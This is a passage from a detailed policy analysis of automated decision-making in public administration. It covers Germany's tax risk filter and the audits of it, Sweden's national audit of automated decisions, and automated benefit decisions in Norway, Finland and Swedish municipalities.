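In 2024, taxpayers or their advisers filed 81.1% of income tax returns electronically. Assuming every fully automated assessment began as an electronic return, software handled at most about 21% of electronic returns without an official's involvement.

The Bundesregierung put the electronic filing share for 2023 at 83% in October 2024 and at 78.8% a year later, without explaining the revision. Both figures are more than five times the *Autofallquote* for that year, so electronic filing was far more common than fully automated assessment, whichever figure is right.

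The gap exists mainly because filing electronically lets the filter check a return but doesn't help the return pass. A single flag sends the case to an official. If every return had ten entries, each with an independent 15% chance of raising a flag, only about 20% of returns would pass, even though 85% of entries would raise no flag. Real flags are not independent, since a taxpayer with a complicated year may raise several at once, but the example shows how a system that automates most of the checking can have a low *Autofallquote*.

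Many entries also can't be checked against an outside source. Employers report wages, but nobody reports how many days an employee drove to work or whether a repair to a rented flat was necessary. The filter can compare such an entry with last year's return or with a limit. If the entry looks unusual, someone may need to ask for the receipt. The 2% random selection accounts for very little of the gap by comparison.

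Berlin's finance department lists more than 20 tax laws passed since 2016 that created extra manual checks. They include tax relief for making homes more energy efficient, a new exemption for solar panels and faster write-offs for residential buildings. Some affect very few cases. Others added work only temporarily, such as a rule that made tax offices issue paper certificates to online traders until an electronic procedure replaced them in 2021.

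The department says that no change in the law now leads to purely manual processing. But each change requires developers to spend time on existing programs instead of automating more cases. Politicians can therefore unintentionally slow the growth of the *Autofallquote* by passing tax breaks that are hard to check.

The one-click tax return that Germany introduced in July 2026 and Hesse's pilot of proposed assessments may raise the rate of fully automated assessments. Both reduce how much a taxpayer has to enter, and data that the tax office already holds should be flagged less often. The effect could still be small, because returns simple enough for these schemes were already the most likely to pass the filter. If software drafts a proposed assessment and the taxpayer accepts it, the decision counts as fully automated unless someone in the tax office reads the draft first. The taxpayer's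 acceptance does not change this, because the taxpayer is not an official.

### What auditors found in Rhineland-Palatinate

A tax administration can raise its *Autofallquote* by making the filter less strict. For example, if it doubled the amount by which a figure may differ from last year's, more returns would pass and the rate would rise at once. The tax lost through undetected errors would not be visible unless officials checked some of the returns that passed. The random selection is supposed to provide this check.

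Auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate checked how well it worked by visiting four tax offices and reviewing 1,164 income tax assessments of 468 taxpayers. Officials should have examined 488 of the assessments in full because they had been randomly selected. The auditors found faults in 293 of those 488, or 60%. The tax offices had set the tax too low by more than €175,000 overall and had not adequately checked items worth almost €2.1 million.

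The 60% is the fault rate for assessments that officials handled, not for fully automated ones. The auditors counted a fault if the official had applied the law incorrectly in a way that did or could affect the tax, or had not looked into the facts sufficiently, so a fault does not necessarily mean the tax bill was wrong. The shortfall averages about €360 across the 488 assessments, though a few large errors may account for much of it.

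The auditors saw no difference in scope or depth between the reviews of random cases and those of ordinary cases, where officials only had to deal with flags. In four out of five random cases, the official did nothing to establish the facts. Officials skipped even simple checks, such as verifying the distance from home to work when the taxpayer's figure looked doubtful. This resembles the overreliance on software that Groothuis and Svensson found.

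When officials check a random sample of returns, the errors they miss make the filter seem more accurate than it is. Suppose 10% of the returns the filter would pass contain an error. If officials find every error, the administration learns that the filter misses errors in 10% of these returns. If they find only 40% of the errors, it will think the figure is 4%. If they look only at the flags, they will find no errors in returns without flags, and the filter will seem perfect.

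Poor checks can also make a useful rule look ineffective. If officials routinely dismiss a certain flag without asking for documents, it will rarely lead to a higher tax bill, and someone may decide to remove it based on this misleading result. More returns would then pass the filter, and the *Autofallquote* would rise.

In almost 40% of the cases the auditors examined, the tax office had not recorded the taxpayer's figures correctly, often because staff had put them under the wrong code. Officials also changed figures without marking the edits. If the same rental expense appears under one code this year and another next year, the filter can't compare them properly, so it may flag an expense that isn't new or miss a change it should have caught.

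The state's tax authority replied that officials had handled most of these cases before it trained them on the random selection, and that they were now changing more returns. It also said that scanning paper returns had greatly reduced manual data entry. It disagreed with the auditors that its routine analyses were inadequate. These analyses relied mainly on the average extra tax that officials found in random cases. The auditors thought this average was of little use to the administration because nobody had recorded in detail why the tax changed. They wanted a close study of enough individual cases to show what the filter had missed.

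Four tax offices in one state are too few to judge the whole country by, and the training may have helped since then. But the auditors note that their colleagues in Bavaria and Berlin reached matching findings in 2018 and 2019. No nationwide rule defined precisely what a full check had to include, which was another reason to expect the problem elsewhere. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz wanted the tax authority to state that officials must ignore minimum amounts, request the necessary receipts, record their reasoning, and not accept a figure merely because it seems plausible. By the time of the audit report, the authority had agreed only to review its instructions.

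### The Bavarian follow-up

Bavaria's audit office, the Bayerischer Oberster Rechnungshof (ORH), criticised the filter in its annual report for 2022. The ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025) summarises the findings and what happened afterwards. The auditors still found defects in the filter more than ten years after its introduction. They recommended better data and more urgent work on the software needed to evaluate it. They considered the faults in the risk class model serious enough for the state to reconsider using the model at all.

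The Bavarian parliament asked the government to fix the defects. In November 2022, the finance ministry reported that it had considered setting up teams to check the quality of work on random cases but had decided against it, because there was no evidence across the states that such teams helped. The ORH pointed out that only North Rhine-Westphalia had them, so evidence from several states could hardly exist. It repeated that Bavaria should stop using the risk classes until someone had established whether they were worth the cost.

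Two years later, the ministry reported that it had covered the random selection at a managers' meeting and in training courses. It had also requested a comparison of how two of the risk classes performed, and the request had been approved and forwarded for a technical feasibility check. In June 2025, the auditors concluded that the ministry had largely addressed their concerns.

That conclusion is generous if the question is how well the filter works. The training may have improved the checks, but the ministry had given no figures to show it. The comparison would only make it possible to evaluate the risk classes, three years after the auditors had called for a review. Together with the findings from Rhineland-Palatinate, this provides little public evidence of how many errors get through the filter. The *Autofallquote* measures reasonably well how often officials are not involved, but nobody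 outside the administration can tell whether it has risen because selection improved or because checks became weaker.

### Who can change the rules

The states have developed tax software together under an agreement called KONSENS since 2007, and under a federal law since 2019. The KONSENS budget was €312 million in 2024, and about a quarter of it went on maintaining existing software. The programs that calculate income tax now use the same legal modules in every state, so one change to this code can affect the assessment of more than 30 million cases a year.

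Federal and state bodies share the authority to change the risk filter. Under section 88(5), the states' finance ministries settle its details in agreement with the federal finance ministry. Joint federal and state working groups do much of the practical work, led by a KONSENS group on evaluation and risk rules. According to the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz, these groups decide how to improve the flags, when to adjust the risk rules and how to cover risks that the filter has missed. They depend on the states for data, so poor checks in one state's tax offices can affect decisions for the whole country.

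A single state can do little alone, as Bavaria found. Its finance ministry wanted the software for evaluating the filter sooner, but the timetable depended on priorities that the federal and state ministries set together. Bavaria also had to consult North Rhine-Westphalia about the risk class model, because the two states share responsibility for it.

States also have some control over what they install. By the end of 2023, KONSENS had delivered 383 software packages, and 291 were in use in every state. In September 2025, Berlin's finance department listed nine that it had not yet introduced, including a tool for analysing the *Autofallquote*, and cited a shortage of staff and more urgent work.

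Germany's arrangements probably make *p*, the chance that the people responsible for the code block an improper change, higher than it would be if one minister ran the system. A finance minister who wanted the filter to single out a political opponent's supporters would need the cooperation of officials who answer to other governments, often led by other parties. This is an inference from the structure, and there is no documented case of a state stopping an abusive rule. The arrangements also cause delays like Bavaria's.

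Secrecy weakens the protection. Section 88(5) forbids the authorities to publish details of the filter if this could endanger the equal and lawful treatment of taxpayers. The ban has a good reason, since people who knew the limits could keep their false claims just below them. But it also prevents journalists and ordinary taxpayers from checking the rules for hidden bias, so only the working groups themselves and auditors with access to the cases can notice it.

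## An audit across agencies: Sweden's count of automated decisions

In 2019, 13 Swedish government agencies made 148 million decisions about people and companies, and software made 121 million of them with no official involved. These figures come from *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), a report by Riksrevisionen, Sweden's national audit office. Unlike Germany's *Autofallquote*, which covers a single tax, they cover areas ranging from student aid to customs.

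The auditors also looked closely at parental benefit, individual income tax and learner's permits. They wanted to know whether automation had saved time and money, and whether the agencies made sure the software's decisions were correct.

### How the auditors counted

Nobody had a list of the agencies that automated their decisions, so the auditors made one. They picked about 70 agencies that seemed to handle many cases, read their annual reports, websites and budget documents, and narrowed the list to 20. When they asked these 20, 14 said they had automated decisions in operation in 2019. All of the 14 except the National Archives answered the survey. The auditors acknowledge that they may have missed some agencies.

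The auditors called a decision fully automated if an IT system made it without a case officer looking at the case. They left out decision support, where software prepares a decision and an official makes it. They made one exception for the Council for Higher Education, whose software prepares decisions that universities formally make, because they thought this process was close enough to full automation.

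When a case fails one of the software's checks, it goes to an official. The official either decides it or fixes the problem and returns it to the system, which repeats the checks and issues the decision. Returned cases are only partly automated, and the count relies on each agency to separate them from fully automated ones.

The total of 148 million is also uncertain, because agencies don't normally add up all their decisions and had to estimate. The auditors discarded the survey's answers about costs and staffing over ten years because they were too unreliable.

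### 82%, 88% or 69%

The 13 agencies made 148 million decisions, 137 million of them in the 112 processes where software made at least some of the decisions. The 121 million fully automated decisions were about 82% of the total and about 88% of those made in processes with some automation.

Riksrevisionen also reports that, on average, 69% of the decisions in a process are fully automated. This average gives every process equal weight, whether it produces thousands of decisions or millions. The share ranges from less than 20% in some processes to 100% in others. The auditors infer from the average that officials decide almost a third of all cases, but this would follow only if the processes were about the same size. By the auditors' totals, 16 million of the 137 million decisions, or about 12%, were not fully automated.

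Even the 82% is probably too high for central government as a whole, because the auditors surveyed only agencies that already had automated decisions. In *Sammanställning av resultat*, a survey by DIGG, Sweden's agency for digital government, 83 of 159 state agencies named case handling as part of their core work in 2020. But officials at agencies outside the audit would have to make 13 million decisions to lower the share to 75%, and 94 million to lower it to 50%. The 94 million is unlikely because the auditors had looked for the agencies with the most cases.

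Automated decision-making looks much rarer in a count of agencies than in a count of decisions. In November 2019, the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch sent freedom of information requests to 321 Swedish government agencies and supporting units. AlgorithmWatch's *Sweden* reports that 213 replied and 15 said they used automated decision-making. This is close to the auditors' count of 14, which makes it less likely that the auditors missed many agencies. AlgorithmWatch concludes that Sweden has few instances of fully automated decision-making, while the auditors call automated decisions common. Both descriptions are reasonable, because few agencies automate their decisions but some of those that do make a very large number.

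### Why three agencies dominate the total

The Social Insurance Agency, the Tax Agency and the Transport Agency made 80% of the automated decisions, or about 97 million, through 46 processes. These processes averaged about 2.1 million decisions each, compared with about 370,000 for the 66 processes at the other ten agencies.

These three agencies deal with a large part of the population, often repeatedly, and they started automating early. Four of the Transport Agency's automated processes date from the 1970s, and the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency each added one in the 1980s. Agencies automated 13 of the 112 processes before 2000, then 50 in the following decade and 47 in the 2010s (the Tax Agency could not date the other two). The oldest processes generally produce the most decisions, presumably because agencies began where there was the most work to save.

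A national average therefore mainly reflects a few very large processes. The Social Insurance Agency doubled the fully automated share of parental benefit decisions from 28% in 2014 to 56% in 2019. If the share had stayed at 28%, the average for all 13 agencies would have been about 0.6 percentage points lower. If the Transport Agency automated every remaining decision on learner's permits, the average would rise by 0.1 points. An agency could fully automate an important but uncommon kind of decision, and the national average would hardly move. By contrast, if parliament abolished a fully automated notice that went to 10 million people, the average would fall from 82% to 80%, even though officials' involvement in the remaining decisions would not change.

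The three processes that the auditors examined closely produced about 8 million automated decisions. The three agencies' other 43 processes produced the remaining 89 million, and the agencies may check those decisions better or worse than the first 8 million.

### Rule-based systems and AI

All 13 agencies used rule-based systems, and none used AI to make decisions. Six used AI somewhere in their work. Three of these (the Public Employment Service, the Tax Agency and the Council for Higher Education) used it within an automated process, either to select cases for checks or manual handling or to sort incoming information. At the Tax Agency, for example, an algorithm reads the comments that people add to their online returns and sends each one to an official with the right expertise. These answers cover 2019, and some agencies may have adopted AI for other tasks since then.

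One agency, which Riksrevisionen does not name in this context, sorted people by personal characteristics, both to make decisions and to choose which cases to check. A programmer can write rules that treat people differently according to who they are, even in software that doesn't learn from data.

### What became faster or cheaper

| | Parental benefit | Income tax | Learner's permits |
|---|---|---|---|
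| Automated since | 2014 | Probably the 1980s | 2010 |
| Decisions in 2019 | 3.3 million | 6.7 million | 353,000 |
| Fully automated share in 2019 | 56% | 89.7% (including sole traders) | 56% |
| Change in administrative costs to 2019 | −23% since 2013 | −50% since 2012 | −9% since 2011 |
| Do auditors attribute the saving to automation? | Yes | No | They cannot tell |

When a parent applies for parental benefit, the software checks their income, their insurance status, their right to benefit for that child and whether they have another benefit for the same period. It awards the benefit if everything is in order, but only officials can refuse an application, in full or in part.

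In 2013, the year before automation, 88% of applicants got a decision within 30 days. The figure rose to 94% in 2014 and was the same in 2019. Fully automated decisions took 3.1 days on average in 2019, compared with 8.3 days for all decisions. This difference overstates the time saved, because the software handles the simplest applications and officials would probably have decided those fastest too.

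The number of case officers fell by 19%, roughly in line with costs. Parental benefit is the only one of the three cases with cost figures from before automation, so it provides the best evidence of a saving. Some of the saving may have come from more parents applying online, as their share rose from 89% to 99% over the same period. The agency said the investment had paid for itself in about a year and a half, but it could not produce documents to support this.

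The cost per decision fell from 269 to 197 kronor, partly because the number of decisions grew from 2.6 million in 2014 to 3.3 million in 2019. Some of this growth came from a change in how parents apply. A parent taking six months of leave receives six decisions if they apply every month, but only one if they apply once. If more parents apply monthly, the cost per decision falls and the count of automated decisions rises, even if parents take the same amount of leave.

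The officials who still handle cases have little room for judgment. They are allowed to handle only the step that the software has flagged. If they suspect another error, they are supposed to leave it and trust the software to stop the case again, even if the error is a common one that the software doesn't check for. Some officials find it hard to trust the system and repeat some of its work. These restrictions leave the agency's officials with less discretion than the fully automated share of 56% suggests.

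**Income tax.** The Tax Agency's costs for individuals' returns fell from 1.3 billion kronor in 2012 to 650 million in 2019. Software had been making these decisions since long before 2012, so its introduction can't explain the fall. The agency had moved staff from checking individuals to checking businesses and had changed how it recorded costs internally, but it could not say how much each change contributed. The fully automated share of decisions also rose, from 86.9% in 2015 to 89.7% in 2019, which may have saved a little.

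People do get their final tax decisions earlier. The share who had theirs by the June decision date rose from 39% in 2010 to 70% in 2019. The main change came in 2017, when the agency began sending the first batch in April instead of June.

People need a learner's permit before they can get a driving licence. The Transport Agency took over handling applications for these permits from Sweden's county administrative boards in January 2010 and automated the work at the same time. Its software checks each application against the road traffic register and the police registers of suspects and offences. It can grant a simple application on the day the last document arrives. Only officials can refuse a complete application, but the software dismisses applications that remain incomplete, so some people get an unfavourable decision that no official has looked at.

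Between 2011 and 2019, the number of applications grew by 32%, while the staff remained at about 70 full-time equivalents. Without comparable figures from the county boards, nobody can say how much cheaper automated processing is than manual processing. The agency now depends on the software because the department does not have enough case officers to process all applications by hand. When the system performed poorly in spring 2019, long queues built up. It could be difficult for an agency to bring officials back into its decisions.

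### Why the auditors found the checks too weak

All three agencies told the auditors that they had found no programming errors that led to wrong decisions in these processes. They had hardly looked for wrong decisions among the fully automated ones, however:

- After June 2020, the Social Insurance Agency left automated decisions out of its regular checks on payments. It planned targeted checks instead, but had not introduced them for parental benefit by October.
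- The Tax Agency checks a random sample of decisions to estimate how much tax it fails to collect. The sample excludes returns that people approve without changes, all of which software decides alone.
- The Transport Agency stopped sampling fully automated permit decisions in 2018 because its samples had never turned up an error.

The agencies relied mainly on testing their software and watching for unusual numbers of cases. Testing can show that the code does what its designers intended, but not whether an applicant gave correct information. In 2016, the Social Insurance Agency checked 1,000 randomly chosen parental benefit cases and found errors in 10% of them, affecting 2% of the days paid. The sample was not limited to automated decisions. The software could not detect when parents claimed benefit for days they had worked, a large risk the agency had known about for years.

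The agency had planned to do more manual checks since it automated the benefit in 2014. In September 2019, it began reviewing another 10,000 randomly selected cases, which it expected to finish by April 2020. By October 2020, it had not finished the review or decided whether to make such checks permanent.

The Tax Agency uses a risk filter to select returns for manual checks, but the auditors found that the agency did too few checks given how many deductions people claimed and what share of these were wrong. Part of the problem was that officials sometimes chose not to carry out checks the system assigned to them. In 2019, the agency's own staff questioned whether its checks were credible. Auditors in Rhineland-Palatinate similarly found that officials did little to investigate randomly selected returns. The Swedish error rates are secret, which rules out comparing error rates in the two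 places.

In the wider survey, 12 of the 13 agencies had found wrong decisions in their automated processes. The most common way of finding them was the agency's own follow-up, but nearly as many agencies had heard about errors from the public or from case officers. If agencies stop checking samples and employ fewer case officers, they will depend more on the public to notice mistakes, and people are unlikely to report a mistake in their favour.

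The English summary of the Swedish National Audit Office's audit, *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), concludes that there is "far too limited follow-up of the correctness of automated decisions". The auditors blamed management and priorities for this, not the technology. They also thought automation had made decisions more predictable and treatment more equal, since every case goes through the same checks. Ten of the 13 agencies agreed that equal treatment had improved, although the auditors found no analysis that measured the effect.

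The audit is also relevant to whether the people who write the code could block an improper order. The head of IT at the Social Insurance Agency said it was hard to find people who could interpret laws and turn them into code. If so, they may be harder to replace than the argument about concentrated control assumes. But in practice no one at the Tax Agency was in overall charge of its automated income tax process. The agency considered its director-general formally responsible for automated decisions, because its internal rules had not delegated them to anyone else.

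### Why Sweden's tax share is so much higher than Germany's

Software alone handled 89.7% of Swedish income tax returns in 2019. Berlin's rate that year was 12.4%, and the rate for Germany as a whole had reached only 16.7% by 2024. The Dutch rate is about 90%, so Germany appears to be the unusual case.

Different definitions could explain the gap only if the Swedish figure included a very large number of returns that officials had corrected and put back into the system. This seems unlikely, because the auditors use the same figures to show that the agency was handling fewer returns manually. Electronic filing can't explain the gap either, since 83% of individuals in Sweden filed online in 2019 and 81% of returns in Germany arrived electronically in 2024. Both countries also send a return to an official if the taxpayer has written an explanation in the free-text field.

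Pre-filled returns are a more promising explanation. The Swedish Tax Agency fills in figures from employers, banks and other lenders before the taxpayer sees the return. Many people can approve it without changes, which leaves little for the software to flag. Germans have usually had to enter more of the figures themselves, so there are more entries that could be flagged. Germany's one-click return, introduced in July 2026, offers a test. If the returns it covers pass the filter much more often than similar returns did before, pre-filling probably explains a good part of the gap.

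Sweden may also have more simple returns. It made about 65 income tax decisions per 100 inhabitants in 2019, while Germany handled about 38 cases per 100 in 2023, partly because German couples can file together. To match the Swedish rate, Germany would need about 22 million more cases. Even if software could decide all of these alone, the *Autofallquote* would rise only to about 51%. A different mix of taxpayers could therefore account for at most about half the gap.

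Finally, Sweden may let more questionable deductions through. Its Tax Agency does not have to examine every return, and it decides how many to check based on risk and available staff. Riksrevisionen found that the agency checked too few deductions, so Sweden's automated share would probably have been somewhat lower if it had checked as many as the auditors thought necessary. But software would still have handled most returns, because doubling the 10.3% that went to officials would leave about 79%. Judging whether the Swedish system is better or merely less strict would require comparing the errors in returns that pass each country's filter, and neither country publishes enough data to do this.

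### What the count leaves out

The audit covers only central government, so it leaves out decisions on social assistance for people who can't support themselves, which Swedish municipalities make. AlgorithmWatch cites a 2019 study by Lupita Svensson, a social work researcher at Lund University, which found that 16 of 290 municipalities used software robots in this work. Only one, Trelleborg, had fully automated decisions. Its decisions would be a tiny fraction of the audit's 121 million, but losing this assistance can matter far more to a household than most routine notices. Because the audit counts every decision equally, it can't show what share of the decisions that matter most to people are made by software.

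Trelleborg also shows that the rules in such systems can be made public. When the municipality would not release its source code, a journalist went to court, and the court ruled that the code was an official record open to the public. Germany, by contrast, keeps the details of its tax filter secret.

Riksrevisionen recommended that the government ask DIGG to develop guidance on how agencies should organise automated decisions. Konstitutionsutskottet, the Swedish parliament's constitutional committee, reports in *Riksrevisionens rapport om automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2021) that the government agreed only in part. The government thought agencies could largely develop this work themselves and that DIGG was best placed to decide what support to give. The committee expected the government to keep following the agencies' work and proposed that parliament take no further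 action.

The auditors did not recommend repeating the count or requiring agencies to record how many decisions they make. Their figures cover only one year, so they can't show whether the overall share of automated decisions is rising. The three detailed cases suggest that the trend varies by type of decision. The automated share doubled in five years for parental benefit, rose slowly for income tax and hardly changed for learner's permits.

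## Benefit agencies: their own reports and field studies

Norway's labour and welfare administration, Nav, made 64% of its child benefit decisions automatically in 2025, according to its annual report, *Årsrapport 2025* (2026). Figures for single benefits show more clearly which decisions are automated than the Swedish audit's national total, which mainly reflected a few very large processes. But each agency chooses what to count, and Finland's Kela publishes a long list of its automated decisions without giving any shares.

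### Automated shares by benefit

Nav's annual report also gives a lower figure for child benefit. Software decided about 55% of national applications (those without a link to another country). Applications with such a link are harder to automate, so including them should lower the share, yet the share of all decisions is higher. The difference probably comes from decisions Nav makes without an application. Nav says it starts many cases itself, such as adjustments after a change in the base amount used to calculate benefits, and that software processes them under fixed rules.

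*Can Computers Automate Welfare?* (Larsson and Haldar, 2021) reports that in 2019, 36,583 people received child benefit because Nav's software had identified them, and 16,840 received it after applying. The software therefore found 68.5% of the new recipients.

*Digitalisation of social protection* (Dubois and Peroni, 2025), a report for the EU agency Eurofound, gives shares for other Norwegian benefits ranging from 22% for unemployment benefit to 61% for parental benefit in 2023. It puts sickness benefit at 26% in 2023 and 70% in December 2024. The 70% figure covers a single month and may count decisions differently, so the real increase could be smaller. Nav's public list of benefits with automated decisions, last updated in March 2024, doesn't mention sickness benefit.

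The dental care subsidy is the most automated benefit at Sweden's Social Insurance Agency. *Striking the Balance* (Enqvist, 2023) reports that software investigates and decides about 99% of these cases without an official. The agency's general child allowance has also been automated since 1979. None of the agency's benefits is fully automated, because every system is built to stop for problems such as missing data.

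In Finland, only about 3% of Kela's 19 million benefit decisions, or roughly 570,000, were automatic by 2020. Kela has automated more benefits since then, so the share is probably higher now. Kela could easily include this share in its statistics. Its *Disability allowance*, for example, sorts decisions into approvals, refusals and terminations, and sorting them by whether software or an official made them would give the share directly.

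| Benefit | Period | Automated share | What the share covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway: child benefit | 2019 | 68.5% | People awarded the benefit | Larsson and Haldar |
| Norway: child benefit | 2025 | 64% | All decisions | Nav |
| Norway: child benefit | 2025 | About 55% | National applications | Nav |
| Norway: parental benefit | 2023 | 61% | Decisions to grant | Dubois and Peroni |
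| Norway: old-age pension | 2023 | 51% | Decisions to grant | Dubois and Peroni |
| Norway: old-age pension | 2025 | No figure | "A large share" of case handling | Nav |
| Norway: sickness benefit | 2023 | 26% | Decisions to grant | Dubois and Peroni |
| Norway: sickness benefit | December 2024 | 70% | Decisions | Dubois and Peroni |
| Norway: unemployment benefit | 2023 | 22% | Decisions to grant | Dubois and Peroni |
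| Sweden: dental care subsidy | Reported in 2023 | About 99% | Cases | Enqvist |
| Sweden: child allowance | Reported in 2023 | No figure | Highly automated | Enqvist |
| Finland: all Kela benefits | By 2020 | About 3% | Decisions | Dubois and Peroni |
| Finland: single Kela benefits | 2026 | No figure | List of automated decisions | Kela |

The 2019 figure for Norwegian child benefit counts people who received the benefit, while the later figures count decisions or applications, so the figures don't show that automation has declined. The annual report's total of about 1.5 million applications in 2025 leaves out sickness benefit for technical reasons, so readers can't calculate the automated share for Nav as a whole from the report.

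### Why nearly a third of Norwegian recipients had to apply

Child benefit in Norway should be easy to automate. A person qualifies by living legally in the country and caring for a child under 18, and only one parent can receive the benefit for each child. Since 1998, Nav's software has created a claim when a new child appears in the national population register. Nav then tells the parent that it is about to award the benefit, so the parent can report any mistake. Payments start the month after the birth.

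Case workers also routinely check new claims for irregularities, and any award they checked before payment began was only partly automated. The 68.5% is therefore the most that software could have decided alone, and the actual share depends on how many claims were checked before payment.

The software's criteria excluded many parents, who had to apply in the usual way. In 2020, they included:

- families with a link to another country, for example because the child was born abroad or the mother was not registered as living in Norway
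- single parents, who may be entitled to a higher rate
- families in which the father was receiving or had received child benefit for other children
- parents who wanted to share the benefit, or wanted the father to receive it
- foster parents, and parents whose child was over six months old when the entitlement began.

The population register already holds the necessary data on most of these families. But the data may not show whether a parent qualifies, or which parent should get the money, and Nav would rather have an official look at such cases than pay the wrong person.

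The size of the excluded group also depends on who is having children. Larsson and Haldar say that an increase in foreign workers since Nav built the system has reduced the proportion of parents who receive the benefit automatically, although the law has stayed largely the same.

Parents who apply wait longer for the benefit, and often have to apply several times before they can prove they are entitled to it. The system works best for established residents in traditional families, but the money matters most to low-income families.

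Larsson and Haldar see this as part of a general problem they call a trilemma. They argue that a system that pays people without an application can achieve only two of three goals: reaching everyone who is entitled, avoiding payments to people who are not, and leaving lawmakers free to write rules without worrying about what computers can process. Nav gave up the first goal. It could reach more families by accepting more mistaken payments, which people would then have to return. Parliament could also make automation easier by excluding foreign workers from the benefit, but their families would lose the money altogether.

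The Norwegian case shows that these goals conflict when the data are incomplete, but it doesn't show that they always conflict. If European countries exchanged reliable data on where parents live and work, Nav could pay more foreign workers automatically without making more mistakes or changing the law. Better data would help less when parents disagree about who should receive the benefit. Families excluded from automatic payment can still apply, so the benefit reaches more people than those paid automatically.

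### Online applications and automated decisions in Europe

Child benefit is among the most automated benefits elsewhere in Europe too. Dubois and Peroni list Austria, Norway and Sweden as countries where most parents don't need to apply. In Estonia and Portugal, parents usually only have to accept an offer. "Automated" here means that people can receive the benefit without applying, though an official might still approve each award. Dubois and Peroni find that agencies rarely automate the whole assessment, and that a person often has to confirm the data or the result, especially for refusals.

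Online applications are much more common. In ten EU countries and Norway, people can apply online for all or all but one of the benefits that Dubois and Peroni cover. People are less likely to be able to apply online for minimum-income and housing benefits, partly because local authorities often run them and have to check applicants' income and assets.

Countries handle online applications in widely different ways. In Slovakia, a digital file for sickness benefit goes to an officer, who calculates the benefit and issues the decision. Malta accepts online applications for housing benefit but assesses them manually. In Hungary, staff process both online and in-person applications, and the main difference is whether they sign the decision digitally or on paper. Counting online applications would make all three countries look far more automated than they are.

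Partial automation can be equally misleading. Hungarian software makes decisions on electronic applications for maternity benefit, but a person checks each decision before the applicant receives it. For German child benefit, software proposes a decision and helps with the calculation, but a clerk has to act in every case. In the Netherlands, an algorithm determines the amount of about 90% of public old-age pensions, but that figure doesn't show how many pension decisions an official examines.

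Estonian unemployment benefit is a clearer example of straight-through processing, since software evaluates the application, calculates the amount and emails the decision. When people apply for a pension in person in Slovakia, staff enter the application and confirm the data, and software then assesses it and makes the final decision. These decisions are partly automated because staff check the data first.

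### Automatic refusals, cancellations and recoveries

Many agencies let software award a benefit but leave refusals to officials. Sweden does this for parental benefit. In Germany, automatic processing of an unemployment benefit application stops if the result would be a refusal. In Norway, case workers assess every refusal of sickness benefit, but the welfare agency, Nav, lets software make some refusals for other benefits. Nav says applicants have the right to have a case worker assess their application, but they need to know this and ask.

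Kela automates the widest range of unfavourable decisions. Of the 27 kinds of automated decision on its list, last modified in October 2026, eight can end or suspend a benefit, although one of these does so only at the recipient's request. Two refuse social assistance, and one is a proposal that a student pay back financial aid. The rest are mostly awards, adjustments and reviews. The list doesn't include how often Kela makes each kind of decision, so it can't be used to work out what share are unfavourable.

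Some of these decisions follow directly from another decision. When Kela awards certain pensions or rehabilitation benefits, a software robot checks whether the household still qualifies for general housing allowance, and Kela ends or corrects the allowance if it doesn't. For the compensation that Kela pays employers for family leave, the robot instead issues a positive decision if it finds nothing that prevents automatic processing.

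Social assistance is the most striking item on the list because people turn to it when they have no other support. Software can refuse an application if the person has not submitted bank statements and nothing else prevents automatic processing. It can also reject bills for expenses that basic social assistance doesn't cover. The list includes no automatic awards of social assistance, so software cannot approve applications.

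Kela requires the facts behind an automated decision to be indisputable. Whether someone has sent in a bank statement may well meet that test, but it doesn't establish whether the person needs help. An official who noticed that the applicant was ill or had misunderstood the request might phone before refusing. The software can do something similar only if its designers anticipated the situation.

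Several other automated decisions depend on people not responding. Kela can automatically cancel some benefits when recipients don't answer a request for information, and end student aid when students don't reply to questions about their progress. Its proposed decisions on student aid become final unless the student asks for a review. If this also applies to proposals to recover money, as the list suggests, a student who misses a letter could owe a debt that no official has examined. Automated recovery has produced wrongful debts on a large scale in some other countries.

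Whether software can refuse claims or only award them also matters for the argument about concentrated control. In the earlier example, a minister unlawfully stops a benefit for people from one town. If software decides 90% of cases and nobody blocks the change to it, only 2.5% of eligible applicants still get the benefit. If the software can only make awards, the change would stop automatic awards to people from the town and send their applications to officials. If officials did not apply the order in a quarter of those cases, 25% of applicants would still be paid, the same as in an office without automation.

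A minister could avoid this by also having the software changed to issue refusals, but that would be a bigger change and harder to hide. An agency that already automates refusals and cancellations offers less protection. Cancellations are especially powerful because they can take money from people who already receive it, without waiting for anyone to apply.

### What Finnish law requires

Kela was automating decisions before Finland had a specific law on automated decision-making. It began awarding maternity grants automatically in August 2021. According to Dubois and Peroni, an ombudsperson objected to benefit decisions made without human involvement because the law was unclear. When the government consulted agencies on a draft law in January 2022, Kela replied in its *APT vaikutustenarviointi* (2022) that the proposed safeguard on appeals would allow its existing automated processes. It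 didn't expect the laws on its benefits to need significant changes.

Finland introduced the new rules in 2023 by amending its Administrative Procedure Act and related rules on information management. Mela (2024), the social insurance institution for farmers, sets out the main conditions in its decision to automate old-age pensions. An official must already have dealt with anything that requires case-by-case consideration, and the software must follow processing rules that people prepared in advance based on the law.

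Kela's *Lapsilisän automaattinen myöntöpäätös* (2024), the Finnish text of its decision to automate child benefit awards, describes further duties. A person must be able to challenge an automatic decision free of charge. The agency must document who is responsible for the system and record its processing rules clearly enough to show that they are lawful. It must also explain how it prevents discrimination. The agency must check that the software matches the documented rules before introducing a procedure and whenever it changes one.

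These duties could provide evidence on the hardest premise of the argument about control, which is that fewer people need to cooperate when an agency changes its rules. An auditor could compare successive versions of the documents and find out who was responsible for each change. Ordinary applicants can learn less, because Kela publishes its decision to use a procedure but keeps the detailed processing rules in a separate document. Nobody can appeal against that decision.

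Documenting the rules is also not enough if people can change the data without leaving a record. In 2025, Norway's national auditor found that Nav had failed to log changes in central databases, and Nav's director left the post as a result.

Nav calls the findings serious and expects to spend several years building a better internal control system. Software can follow its documented rules exactly and still make a wrong decision if someone has altered a record it relies on.

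### Social assistance in two Swedish municipalities

Social assistance in Sweden leaves more to officials' judgement than child benefit does, because the law gives few details on how to assess a household's needs. In 2021, researchers interviewed 17 managers and staff in two small municipalities, which they called Västerby and Sydstad. Both had introduced software to save time, but it did very different things in each.

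In Västerby, the software applied fixed rules to electronic applications and suggested decisions. Case workers no longer met the applicants. One said each handled 150 to 170 households, compared with perhaps 30 in other municipalities. Staff attributed this partly to a reorganisation in which job coaches took over advising and motivating applicants.

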